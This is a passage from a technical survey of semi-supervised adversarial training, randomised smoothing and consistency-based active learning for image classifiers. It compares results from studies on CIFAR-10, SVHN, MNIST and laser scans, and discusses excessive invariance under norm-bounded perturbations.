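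The largest pool made results worse, which Uesato and colleagues blame on images that belong to none of the ten classes. They also had to duplicate images in classes with fewer than 50,000 suitable ones to keep the classes balanced. The equally large pool of Carmon and colleagues helped, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to attribute this to better selection.

Later tests suggest that most reported robustness scores were too high. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one of 49 cases, and the difference was more than 10 points in 13 of them. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng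 and Tang, 2022) used a program to choose the combination of attacks. This gave a stronger evaluation than the previous best on 29 of 45 leading defences.

Carmon and colleagues measured the 62.5% for robust self-training using gradient attacks tuned against their own model, with 40 steps and 5 restarts. Their evaluation was more thorough than usual for the time, but the figure is probably still too high. Researchers have since surpassed these scores with larger pools of images and with generated images.

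### Why the consistency loss alone did worse

In ordinary semi-supervised learning, consistency losses had mostly beaten plain pseudo-labels. For robustness the order was reversed. Carmon and colleagues adapted virtual adversarial training by applying the TRADES divergence to the pool without any pseudo-labels. Apart from an optional entropy penalty, their objective is that of robust self-training with one term missing, the ordinary loss on the pseudo-labels:

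$$w\sum_j -\log p_\theta(\tilde y_j\mid \tilde x_j)$$

The comparison therefore comes close to measuring what the pseudo-labels contribute by themselves:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Plus the consistency loss on the pool | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Plus pseudo-labels and the consistency loss | 89.7% | 62.5% |

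The consistency loss on 500,000 images added about one point, and the pseudo-labels added another six. Robust self-training was ahead by 3 to 6 points across these results and those for the certified version of the method.

Carmon and colleagues tested several possible causes on a smaller network. Holding the target prediction constant, as Miyato and colleagues had done, made no difference. Neither did changing how the network normalises altered images or how much weight the pool gets. Robust accuracy was 53.6% without the entropy penalty, which had helped in ordinary semi-supervised learning, but fell to 43.4% with a penalty weight of 0.6 and to 15.4% with a weight of 3.

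The two remaining explanations are conjectures, and no experiment distinguished between them. One is that the pseudo-labels are accurate enough for the network to learn from directly, so it helps to fix them in advance. The other is that a network in robust training never becomes accurate enough on unaltered images to provide good targets for itself. The test error rates make this plausible, since the network that supplied the pseudo-labels misclassified 4.0% of unaltered test images and the network trained with the consistency loss misclassified 16.8%.

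Uesato and colleagues' comparison of fixed and online targets somewhat supports the second. Fixed targets did better on CIFAR-10, where robust training lowers ordinary accuracy a lot, and equally well on SVHN, where it lowers accuracy only a little.

The two groups got different results when they let gradients pass through the online target. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the network learned to give every class the same probability on pool images, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance. Carmon and colleagues still got slightly better results than they did without a pool. Whether the network collapses evidently depends on other details of the training.

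### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certified accuracy, which no later attack can lower. It turns any classifier *f* into a smoothed classifier *g* by adding random Gaussian noise to the image many times and taking the class that *f* gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_y\; P\big(f(x+\text{noise})=y\big)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far an attacker can then move an image without changing the answer. Moving the image by a distance *r* moves the centre of the noise by *r*, and if *r* is small compared with the noise's standard deviation σ, the noisy images before and after the move are mostly the same ones. If *f* gives the leading class with probability *p* before the move, it gives it afterwards with a probability of at least

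$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. This stays above one half, so that the class keeps its lead, as long as *r* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 96%, the guaranteed distance is about 0.44, for pixel values between 0 and 1. To certify an image, Carmon and colleagues estimated *p* from 10,000 noisy copies and allowed a 0.1% chance of error, so the guarantee is statistical.

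Smoothing works well only if *f* copes with noise. They therefore replaced the worst alteration in the TRADES loss with an average over random noise, a method called stability training:

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2I)}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

The unlabelled images are given pseudo-labels as before, and adding them to stability training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3 to 5 points. At a distance of 0.435, which covers every change of at most 2 out of 255 per pixel, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. On SVHN, certified accuracy at the same distance was 65.0% without the extra images, 69.7% when they had pseudo-labels and 70.0% when they had their true labels.

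These gains are the most reliable evidence from 2019 that unlabelled images improve robustness, but the permitted changes are only a quarter as large as in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. Stability training was also more sensitive to the choice of pool, and it did worse than training without a pool when no more than a fifth of the pool was relevant.

### Are poor pseudo-labels the bottleneck?

A network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels makes few mistakes, so better pseudo-labels could not improve the results much. There is more to gain when labels are few, and Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind TRADES) argue that whether the method succeeds then depends on the quality of the pseudo-labels.

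In one study, researchers trained networks adversarially on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a pool of up to 46,000 others, varying the share of pool labels that were correct. Ordinary and robust accuracy both rose with that share, and the share mattered more as the pool grew. A network trained on the 4,000 labelled images pseudo-labelled only about 73% of the pool correctly, compared with about 82% on SVHN with 1,000 labels. Enlarging the pool couldn't improve the labelling network, because it never learned from the pool.

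Zhang and colleagues' remedy, robust co-training, builds on the two networks they trained to agree on the pool. To stop the two from becoming the same function, they also train each network on adversarial examples made against the other. Identical networks would misclassify the same examples, so this training makes the two differ. One of them then pseudo-labels the pool, and a third network trains adversarially on the pseudo-labelled pool.

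The share of correct pseudo-labels rose to between 80% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and between 89% and 92% on SVHN, and was higher for larger pools. The third network had higher ordinary and robust accuracy than a network trained by robust self-training, with both network designs and both adversarial losses tested.

Uesato and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wrong labels. They trained the pseudo-labelling network on between 500 and 20,000 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. They then used its labels on a pool of 16,000 images, alongside 4,000 labelled images. Robust accuracy was nearly flat for error rates between 7% and 23%. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points higher than with the labelled images alone. For networks trained without attacks, each extra point of pseudo-label error lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.78 points. Their hypothesis, which fits the results, is that the network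 mainly learns to be stable from the pool, and that it can do so even from images with wrong labels.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. An error rate of 27% (73% correct) is just beyond the range where robust accuracy was flat, and Zhang and colleagues used a pool nearly three times as large. Poor pseudo-labels are probably a real limit when labels are scarce, but co-training isn't needed to remove it, since any good semi-supervised method, such as FixMatch, can supply the labels.

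### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues' ordinarily trained network was 96.0% accurate, compared with 84.9% for TRADES. One explanation is that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating segments. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues doubt that this applies to photographs in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). People classify an image and its altered copy equally well, so an accurate and robust classifier exists. The gap between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also narrowed as they added labelled images, which suggests that the gap comes from a shortage of data.

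They use linear regression to show how correctly labelled extra training data can do harm. Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of three features, and the true weights of features 1 and 2 are 4 and 0. The only training example is zero in both features, so it contains no information about their weights. A learner that prefers small weights sets both to 0.

We then add a second example in which features 1 and 2 both equal 1 and feature 3 is zero. Its correct answer is 4, so the two weights must add up to 4, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is 2 and 2. The weight of feature 1 has improved, but the weight of feature 2, which was right before, is now wrong by 2. If feature 1 has a variance of 1 and feature 2 a variance of 10, the expected squared error rises from 4² = 16 to 2² + 10·2² = 44.

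Self-training corrects this because unlabelled inputs show how much each feature varies. Among the weights that fit both examples, it picks those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the first learner's. Changing the weight of feature 2 alters those predictions a lot, so feature 1 gets nearly all of the total weight of 4. The weights are about 3.64 and 0.36, and the expected squared error is about 1.5. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than ordinary training and achieves the lowest possible robust error.

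For neural networks they make a weaker claim. On CIFAR-10 with Carmon and colleagues' pool of unlabelled images, robust self-training had lower standard and robust error than adversarial training alone, whatever the number of labelled images, and it helped most when there were few. The same held when the attacker could rotate and shift the images instead of changing pixel values.

On CIFAR-10, robust self-training reached an ordinary accuracy of 89.7%, which recovers only 4.8 of the 11.1 points that TRADES loses relative to ordinary training. A badly chosen pool of unlabelled images can make the loss worse. With their pool of 500,000, Uesato and colleagues trained a model whose ordinary accuracy was only 78.3%. On SVHN, robust and ordinary self-training both reached 97.1%, so robustness did not reduce accuracy there, though the perturbation limit was half as large and the images are easier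 to classify.

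## 2018–2025: sending inconsistent examples to annotators

People can correct a network's wrong pseudo-labels, but in some fields their time is expensive. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis*, report that a radiologist needs about an hour to outline the brain tumours in one patient's scans, and that the median hourly rate for a radiologist in the United States is $219. Query by committee and co-testing used a small number of human labels on inputs where two predictors disagreed. With a single deep network, the two predictions can come from the input and an altered copy of it.

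### Select, annotate, retrain

The procedure for a deep network is a loop:

1. People label a small random sample of the pool.
2. Train the network on the labelled inputs with the ordinary loss, and on the rest of the pool with a consistency loss.
3. Compute the network's predictions on every unlabelled input and on several altered copies of it. Score the input by how much these predictions differ.
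4. Send the inputs with the highest scores to annotators.
5. Add the new labels to the labelled set and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The committee methods of the 1990s could update after every label. Wang and colleagues point out that this is impractical for deep networks, which are slow to retrain and may hardly improve after a single new example. Step 4 therefore selects a batch, which can range from a few dozen inputs to several thousand. Many earlier methods left out the consistency loss in step 2 and used the pool only as a source of images to label.

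### Variance over altered copies

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency-based Semi-supervised Active Learning*, score an input *x* by how much its class probabilities vary over the original and *N* altered copies:

$$\mathcal{E}(x)=\sum_{\ell}\mathrm{Var}\big[\,p(\ell\mid x),\;p(\ell\mid\tilde x_1),\;\dots,\;p(\ell\mid\tilde x_N)\,\big]$$

The sum runs over the classes ℓ. In their main experiments they made 50 copies of each image by flipping and cropping it, though five copies worked about as well.

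Gao and colleagues base their case for this score on the consistency loss in step 2. By the time the network scores the pool, it has already been trained to give the same answer for every copy of each image in it. Where its answers still differ despite this training, they argue that a human label is worth paying for because it determines which answer is right.

The usual alternative is to select inputs by entropy, which is highest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. The two scores can lead to different choices. Suppose there are two classes and three versions of each input, the first of which is the original:

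| Input | Probability of the first class | Summed variance | Entropy on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| B | 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.47 bits |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |

For B, the mean is 0.567 and the variance is 0.082. The second class has the same variance, so the sum over both classes is about 0.16. Disagreement selects B, while entropy selects C. Entropy on the original is the same for A and B.

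The better choice depends on what C is. If C is too blurred for anyone to classify, or belongs to none of the classes, its label would teach the network little or even mislead it. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid the most uncertain images. But C could also be a clear picture of a kind the network has not yet learned, and the variance score would leave it in the pool. Neither score selects A, though the network may be confidently wrong about it.

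The variance can also be higher for a large change in confidence than for a small change that switches the predicted class, although only the switch proves an error. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 give a summed variance of 0.04, although the predicted class never changes. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.5 give only 0.003, although the first two versions get different answers and one of them must be wrong.

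Hong, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Active Learning with Augmentation-based Consistency Estimation*, blank out a random patch in each of *K* copies of an image and score the image by the squared difference between the network's outputs, averaged over all pairs of copies. For any *K* numbers, this average equals the variance multiplied by 2*K*/(*K* − 1), so both methods would rank the pool identically if they used the same copies. For input B the factor is 3, and the pairwise score is 0.49. Hong and colleagues also use this quantity as a training loss, but on the labelled images.

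### Results with small label budgets

Gao and colleagues tested their score on CIFAR-10. They trained every network with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that includes a consistency loss, and started from 100 random labels. The baselines were random selection, entropy and k-center, which picks images that are far from all the labelled ones in the network's last layer. These are the accuracies, averaged over five runs:

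| Labels | Random | Entropy | k-center | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 87.78% | 88.24% | 88.75% | 90.23% |
| 500 | 90.50% | 89.95% | 90.94% | 91.84% |
| 1,000 | 91.95% | 91.53% | 92.34% | 92.93% |
| 2,000 | 92.81% | 92.42% | 93.30% | 93.78% |
| 4,000 | 93.45% | 93.28% | 94.03% | 94.57% |

Selecting examples by the variance score gave higher accuracy with 2,000 labels than random selection did with 4,000. Selecting by entropy did worse than random selection with 500 or more labels. Training with all 50,000 labels gave 95.83% accuracy.

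They examined the selected images to find out why. The top 1% of the pool by variance contained more confidently misclassified images than the top 1% by entropy. This is expected from the table of A, B and C, because entropy computed on the original alone ranks every confident prediction low, right or wrong. Both scores also selected more images from the classes where the network made more mistakes.

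When Gao and colleagues trained on labelled images alone, variance lost its advantage over entropy. With 3,000 labels, accuracy was 82.75% for variance, 82.67% for entropy and 80.81% for random selection. They therefore discourage using the score without semi-supervised training. The result also fits their reason for the score, since without a consistency loss many predictions are inconsistent only because the network wasn't trained to make them agree.

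They report some much larger gains that provide little evidence about selection. With 150 labels, for example, their full method was 39 points more accurate than a model trained only on the labelled images that k-center chose. Nearly all of that gap comes from training on the unlabelled pool, since random selection with semi-supervised training reached 87.78% with 250 labels.

### Scores from adversarial attacks

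Flips and crops test only a few of the ways an input can be altered, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the alteration to which the network is most sensitive. An attack-based score can measure how far an input must move before the predicted label changes, or how much the prediction can change within a fixed distance.

*Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (Ducoffe and Precioso, 2018) takes the first approach. Its method, DFAL, sends annotators the images it estimates to be closest to the network's decision boundary. Nobody can compute an image's exact distance to the boundary of a deep network, so DFAL estimates it with an attack called DeepFool. DeepFool approximates the network by a linear classifier around the current image, moves the image to that classifier's boundary, and repeats this until the network's prediction changes. The size of the total change is an upper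 estimate of the distance, because a smaller change may also cross the boundary.

It then adds both the image and its adversarial copy to the training set under the same label. This doubles the training data without further annotation. It also means that the comparison with other methods isn't purely a test of selection, because the other networks didn't get the adversarial copies. The accuracies with 1,000 labels and a network called VGG8 were:

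| Selection | MNIST | Shoe-Bag | Quick-Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFAL | 98.59% | 99.50% | 93.91% |
| k-center | 97.88% | 99.12% | 92.62% |
| Entropy | 94.60% | 83.75% | 91.03% |
| Random | 94.46% | 97.08% | 89.94% |
| All labels | 98.98% | 99.50% | 96.75% |

Shoe-Bag contains photographs of shoes and handbags, and Quick-Draw contains simple drawings in four classes. DFAL needed 4,810 Quick-Draw labels to match the accuracy of training on all 444,971. It was also about six times as fast as k-center at picking ten images out of 800. On Shoe-Bag, though, k-center needed fewer labels than DFAL to match the accuracy of training on the full set.

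The selected images were sometimes useful to other networks as well. When Ducoffe and Precioso trained VGG8 on 1,000 MNIST images chosen for a smaller network, it reached 97.80% accuracy, compared with 94.46% for random images. But Quick-Draw images chosen for VGG8 were no better than random ones for the smaller network.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Intelligence Orchestration*, take the second approach and combine it with the variance score. Their method, IDEAL, makes *K* visibly altered copies of each input and computes the variance as Gao and colleagues do. It then runs the one-step search of virtual adversarial training from each copy *x̃ₖ* to find a perturbation *rₖ*, and adds up the divergences:

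$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid\tilde x_k)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid\tilde x_k+r_k)\big)$$

Since the two scores have different scales, IDEAL converts each to a percentile of the pool and takes a weighted average, with 0.4 on the variance and 0.6 on the divergence. An input at the 90th percentile for variance and the 50th for divergence gets a score of 66. For text, IDEAL makes the visible alteration by translating the sentence into another language and back. The attack perturbs the network's internal representation of the sentence, because one can't change a word by a tiny amount.

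IDEAL takes the inputs with the highest combined scores as candidates. It then ranks them by each one's entropy multiplied by its average similarity to the other candidates, and sends those ranked highest to annotators.

On CIFAR-100 with 12,500 labels and semi-supervised training, Guo and colleagues removed one part at a time:

| Selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| IDEAL | 72.23% |
| Without the variance score | 71.38% |
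| Without the adversarial divergence | 71.09% |
| Without either, leaving the second ranking | 70.19% |
| Random | 69.82% |

Each figure varies by about 0.2 points between runs. The inconsistency scores account for most of the gain over random selection, and removing the adversarial score reduces that gain slightly more than removing the variance does. Entropy weighted by similarity adds little on its own.

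They also estimated how much money the method saves. For Chinese court documents, where experts charge $0.91 per label, IDEAL reached 88.36% accuracy with 5,000 labels ($4,550). The method of Gao and colleagues needed 7,000 labels ($6,370) for 87.77%, and random selection needed 9,000 ($8,190) for 87.71%. These costs cover only annotation, not the computation for scoring the pool and retraining the network in every round.

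A linear classifier shows when an attack can add anything to entropy. Suppose it computes a score *s* = *w*ᵀ*x* + *b* and turns it into the probability *p* of the first of two classes. The distance to the boundary, and the largest divergence within a small distance ε, are then

$$\text{distance}=\frac{|s|}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \text{divergence}\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,p(1-p)\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

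Because the vector *w* is the same for every input, all three scores rank the pool in the same order. Inputs with *s* near zero have the smallest distance, the largest divergence and the highest entropy. A deep network's output is more sensitive around some images than others, so the rankings differ. An attack can reveal fragile predictions that entropy misses because the network is confident in them.

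### Comparison with better training

Selecting examples to label has to work better than choosing them at random, and that baseline has become much stronger. In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) reimplemented several selection methods and used the same training procedure for all of them. The methods included entropy, k-center, a method that learns to predict the network's loss, and a committee of five networks. The committee, a deep-learning version of query by committee, scores an image by the share of its networks that disagree with the most common prediction.

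Without image augmentation, every method beat random selection on CIFAR-10, the best by 3.2 points. With strong augmentation, accuracy rose sharply for all of them, and the differences between methods shrank to within 0.4 points. Networks trained with UDA, the consistency method that alters images strongly, were almost as accurate with 5,000 random labels as the selection methods were with 20,000 labels and no semi-supervised training.

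Combining selection with UDA added at most 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. The method with that gain did worse than the other selection methods on CIFAR-100 and struggled to match random selection. With only 250 new labels per round on CIFAR-10, or 500 on CIFAR-100, no method combined with UDA consistently beat random selection, and some were considerably worse.

Unlike Mittal and colleagues, Gao and colleagues tested disagreement over altered copies. They gave random selection the same semi-supervised training, so their gain of 2.5 points with 250 labels can't come from the weaker baseline that Mittal and colleagues criticise. The choice of score doesn't fully explain the conflict, because K-center also beat random selection at every budget in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but not in the small-budget tests with UDA. The training method evidently affects which images are worth labelling.

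Improvements in training have also reduced error more than careful selection of examples has. FixMatch reached an error of 5.07% on CIFAR-10 with 250 randomly chosen labels, while Gao and colleagues reached 5.43% with 4,000 carefully selected ones. The two results come from different code bases, but the gap between 250 and 4,000 labels is too wide for differences in implementation to explain.

CIFAR-10 is an easy case, though. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, IDEAL was still 2.4 points ahead of random selection when both used semi-supervised training. Selection is probably still useful where labelling random examples and using a good consistency loss leaves many errors, and where each label takes a radiologist's time. Before trying selection, it helps to measure how well a model does with the unlabelled pool and labels for randomly chosen examples.

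### The first rounds

An untrained network's predictions are arbitrary, so its scores can't guide the choice of images to label, and the loop starts with a random sample instead. If that sample is too small, the network learns a boundary in the wrong place, the scores select images near it, and labelling them helps less than labelling images chosen at random. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

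Gao and colleagues compared different numbers of random starting labels on CIFAR-10. When both runs had reached 150 labels, the one that began with 50 did clearly worse than the one that began with 100. Starting with 150 or 200 was also worse than starting with 100, because fewer of the labels then went to examples the method chose. A consistency loss helps by making the first network much more accurate than it would be from the labels alone.

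To decide when to stop labelling at random, they suggest tracking how far the average prediction over the pool is from the expected class shares. If *p*(*y*) is the expected share of class *y* and *p̂*(*y*) is the average probability that the network gives it, the measure is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log\hat p(y)$$

For ten equally common classes, the measure's minimum is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, which the network reaches when its average prediction gives each class equal probability. On CIFAR-10 with semi-supervised training, the measure stopped falling at around 100 to 150 labels, about where the loss on the full labelled training set levelled off.

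The measure needs no labelled validation set, but the theory behind it is weak. Gao and colleagues prove that it gives lower and upper bounds on the loss over the whole dataset. For 50,000 equally likely images in ten balanced classes, the lower bound can be as low as 2.3 − ln 50,000 = −8.5, which is uninformative because the loss is never negative. The upper bound is never below 2.3, the loss of a network that gives every class 10%. A network can also have balanced predictions while mistaking equal numbers of cats for dogs and dogs for cats. The support for the measure is the correlation they observed, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

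### Near-duplicates at the top of the list

Scoring each image without considering the others in the batch can lead to redundant labelling. If the pool contains a hundred similar photographs of the same unusual car, the network may be inconsistent on all of them for the same reason. They then all rank at the top of the list, although labelling one or two might correct the whole group. A learner that updates after every label avoids this, because the scores of the other ninety-nine fall once it has learned from the first.

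Ducoffe and Precioso suggest that this is why several methods designed to request one label at a time did not always beat random selection when used to request batches. Wang and colleagues add that the top of the list can contain too many images from the same class. Both recommend choosing the batch as a whole, with some reward for variety.

This problem seems to affect the variance score less than entropy. Gao and colleagues measured the average distance between the images in the top 1% of the pool. Entropy picked images that lay close together, while the variance score picked images about as far apart as random selection and k-center did. Batch size made no clear difference. With 200 labels in total, accuracy was 89.5%, 89.2% and 89.3% for batches of 25, 50 and 100. Those batches are small, so the result might not hold for a commercial project that labels thousands of images at once.

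IDEAL's second ranking favours candidates that resemble the others, to avoid picking images unlike the rest of the pool. But this could bring more near-duplicates into the batch, because they resemble each other so closely. The ranking raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 0.3 points.

### Laser scans in reverse order

Rivera and colleagues tested an even simpler score on object detection. Their network draws boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians in laser scans of streets. They count the boxes *N*ₒ that it finds in a scan and the boxes *N*ₐ that it finds in the scan's mirror image, and compute

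$$S=\frac{|N_o-N_a|}{\max(N_o,N_a)}$$

Two boxes in the original and four in the mirror image give a score of 0.5, while 20 boxes and 22 give 0.09. Training started with 371 labelled scans out of 3,712 and added another 371 in each round, without using the unlabelled ones.

They expected the most inconsistent scans to be the most useful. In a preliminary test that ranked the pool only once, those scans did worse than random selection while the labelled share was between 20% and 40%. So they reversed the order and first labelled the scans with the lowest inconsistency scores above zero. In otherwise identical full runs, this order improved the average detection score by 2.43% over random selection, while the original order was 0.05% worse than random. The best version matched random selection with half as many labelled scans.

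Their explanation is mostly about object count rather than disagreement. A scan with *N* boxes can't have a nonzero score below 1/*N*, so the lowest nonzero scores belong to scans with many objects. The method therefore ranks scans roughly by object count, and a labelled scan with twenty cars contains more training data than one with two. When the score wasn't divided by the number of boxes, the advantage over random selection disappeared. The method saves money for someone who pays annotators by the scan, but may save nothing for someone who pays by the box.

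The gain is also uncertain. Rivera and colleagues ran each setting three times and plotted the best run, and most of the improvements were only a point or two. A more complex score, which checked whether the boxes in the two scans overlapped, did slightly worse than random selection. The researchers suspect that it mostly picked up small errors in the position of distant objects, where the disagreement may be real but not worth labelling.

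### Selection for robust accuracy

The evaluations by Gao and colleagues, by Ducoffe and Precioso, and in IDEAL all measured accuracy on unaltered inputs, even where the selection used an attack. *Robust Active Learning* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021), from a different group, measured how selection affects robust accuracy. After each round of annotation, the network trains on adversarial copies of the labelled images, generated with the attack of Mądry and colleagues.

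They compared random selection with ten existing scores on four image collections and six combinations of data and network, and trained 15,105 networks in all. One of the scores was DeepFool distance, without the extra adversarial copies. Another, called BALD, favours images on which versions of the network with different units switched off disagree, so it is a form of query by committee. The robust accuracies under AutoAttack, when the label budget had run out, include these:

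| Data and network | Labels | Random | Entropy | BALD | DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 5,000 | 63.85% | 51.88% | 56.55% | 52.45% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 6,000 | 31.90% | 18.71% | 28.51% | 18.11% |
| SVHN, VGG8 | 10,000 | 28.17% | 21.57% | 25.32% | 23.15% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 25,000 | 35.70% | 29.37% | 33.17% | 35.48% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 25,000 | 37.38% | 32.01% | 35.27% | 36.91% |

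Random selection gave higher robust accuracy than all ten scores in all six combinations. In the last row, DeepFool distance had lower robust accuracy than random selection despite its higher accuracy on unaltered images (81.07% compared with 75.29%). Accuracy on unaltered images therefore does not show which labels help adversarial training.

Guo and colleagues blame the bias of the scores, each of which fills the training set with unusual images, such as those with high entropy. They compared the entropy distribution of the selected images with that of the whole pool, and found that methods with a larger difference had lower robust accuracy. On SVHN the correlation averaged −0.65. It was calculated from only eleven methods per round, several of them close variants, so it doesn't establish the cause.

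Their own method, DRE, divides the pool into 50 bands by entropy and samples at random from each, so that the selected images have the same spread of entropy as the pool. It beat random selection in five of the six combinations, by 0.75 to 3.84 points, and lost by 0.39 points on CIFAR-10 with VGG16. The gains are surprising because a large random sample already has nearly the same spread of entropy as the pool. DRE is essentially random selection with slightly less random variation, and its success is evidence against concentrating on inconsistent images.

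DRE also did well in a second experiment, in which a further 1% to 10% of the test images were selected and a finished network was retrained on adversarial copies of them. It gave the highest robust accuracy in most of 144 comparisons, though many of the differences on CIFAR-10 were a few tenths of a percentage point.

None of the ten scores in these experiments measured variance over altered copies, and the networks did not learn from the unlabelled images. Both omissions matter for adversarial training with an unlabelled pool. In robust self-training, the unlabelled images would have pseudo-labels, so a human label would be useful only where the pseudo-label is wrong.

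An attack may be poor at finding images with wrong pseudo-labels. In the invented example of 100 images, only four of the 34 selected by the attack have wrong pseudo-labels, or 12%, compared with 10% in a random batch. Adversarial training can use the other 30 without annotation because their pseudo-labels are already right. Selection by attack is useful in this setting only if the classifier's wrong answers are much easier to change than its right ones.

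## 2018–2022: pairs that are not equivalent, and what annotators decide

Consistency losses and disagreement scores both assume that the two members of a pair should get the same answer. If they shouldn't, a model that answers them differently may be right both times. A disagreement can therefore mean that the model is wrong on one member, or that the two members deserve different labels:

| | Model gives one answer to both | Model gives two different answers |
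|---|---|---|
| Both members have the same correct label | Right on both or wrong on both | At least one error |
| The members have different correct labels | At least one error | Possibly right on both |

A consistency loss treats every case in the right-hand column as an error. In the bottom row, it pushes the model from a pair of answers that may both be correct to a pair that must contain a mistake. An annotator can tell the two rows apart by looking at the inputs.

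Choosing pairs by disagreement makes the problem worse, because it raises the share of pairs that are not equivalent. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 pairs are not equivalent, and that a model answers the two members differently on 180 of those and on 5% of the other 9,800. Its answers then differ on 670 pairs, of which 27% are not equivalent, compared with 2% of the whole pool. If better training cuts the 5% to 1% and the 180 stay the same, the share rises to 65%, so more of the remaining disagreements are legitimate as the model improves.

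### Images that change class within the limits

A model can also react too little to changes in its input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied alterations that change what an image shows but not the network's answer. They call this failure excessive invariance.

To find images that look different but get the same classification, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, classifies the image using one number per class, and doesn't use the rest. They took the class scores from one photograph and the unused numbers from another, and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. A gradient search found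 the same weakness in ResNet-152, a standard network that can't run backwards.

They blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding some features that predict the label but not for using all of them. In one test, they added a single pixel to each handwritten training digit, whose position revealed the digit's class. A standard network made no training errors but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the pixel. A modified loss that discourages the network from leaving class information in the ignored numbers reduced the reversible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%.

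Those alterations could be of any size. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that excessive invariance also occurs within the size limits used for adversarial training, and that networks trained to be robust within those limits are more prone to it than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explained why and tested it with people.

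Let ε\*(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that gives the image *x* a different true class. If the training limit ε is below ε\*(*x*), a harmless change slightly larger than ε may still fool the network. If ε is above ε\*(*x*), the perturbation set contains an image of another class, and a network that is stable throughout the set must misclassify that image. No choice of ε avoids both problems when some harmless changes are larger than some meaningful ones, as is often the case in photographs. For example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, then made a random change of the same overall size that was imperceptible. They also proved that a distance measure without this defect would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify each image by the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

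For the human study they used MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit to resemble it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as changing the class if at least 70% of people agreed on a label other than the original:

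| Permitted change | Class changed, by program | Class changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Up to 0.3 on every pixel | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 on every pixel | 37% | 88% |
| Any change to a few pixels (about 26 in successful cases) | 55% | – |

These figures show that for many digits, the perturbation set contains at least one image that people put in a different class, even though adversarial training still requires the original label for it. They don't measure the share of all permitted alterations that change the class, because the program and the researcher were looking for ones that did.

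On digits whose class had changed within the 0.3 limit, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time. A network trained adversarially with that limit never agreed with them, though there were few images. Another network had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, this network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof behind the certificate is sound, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even when the change has made that label wrong.

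Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault because MNIST contains only centred, tidied digits, and images halfway between two classes are rare. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. One feature, equal to +½ or −½, determines the true class. Another, equal to +1 or −1, matches the class in, say, 99% of the dataset. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore has 99% robust accuracy, although a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature can change the true class.

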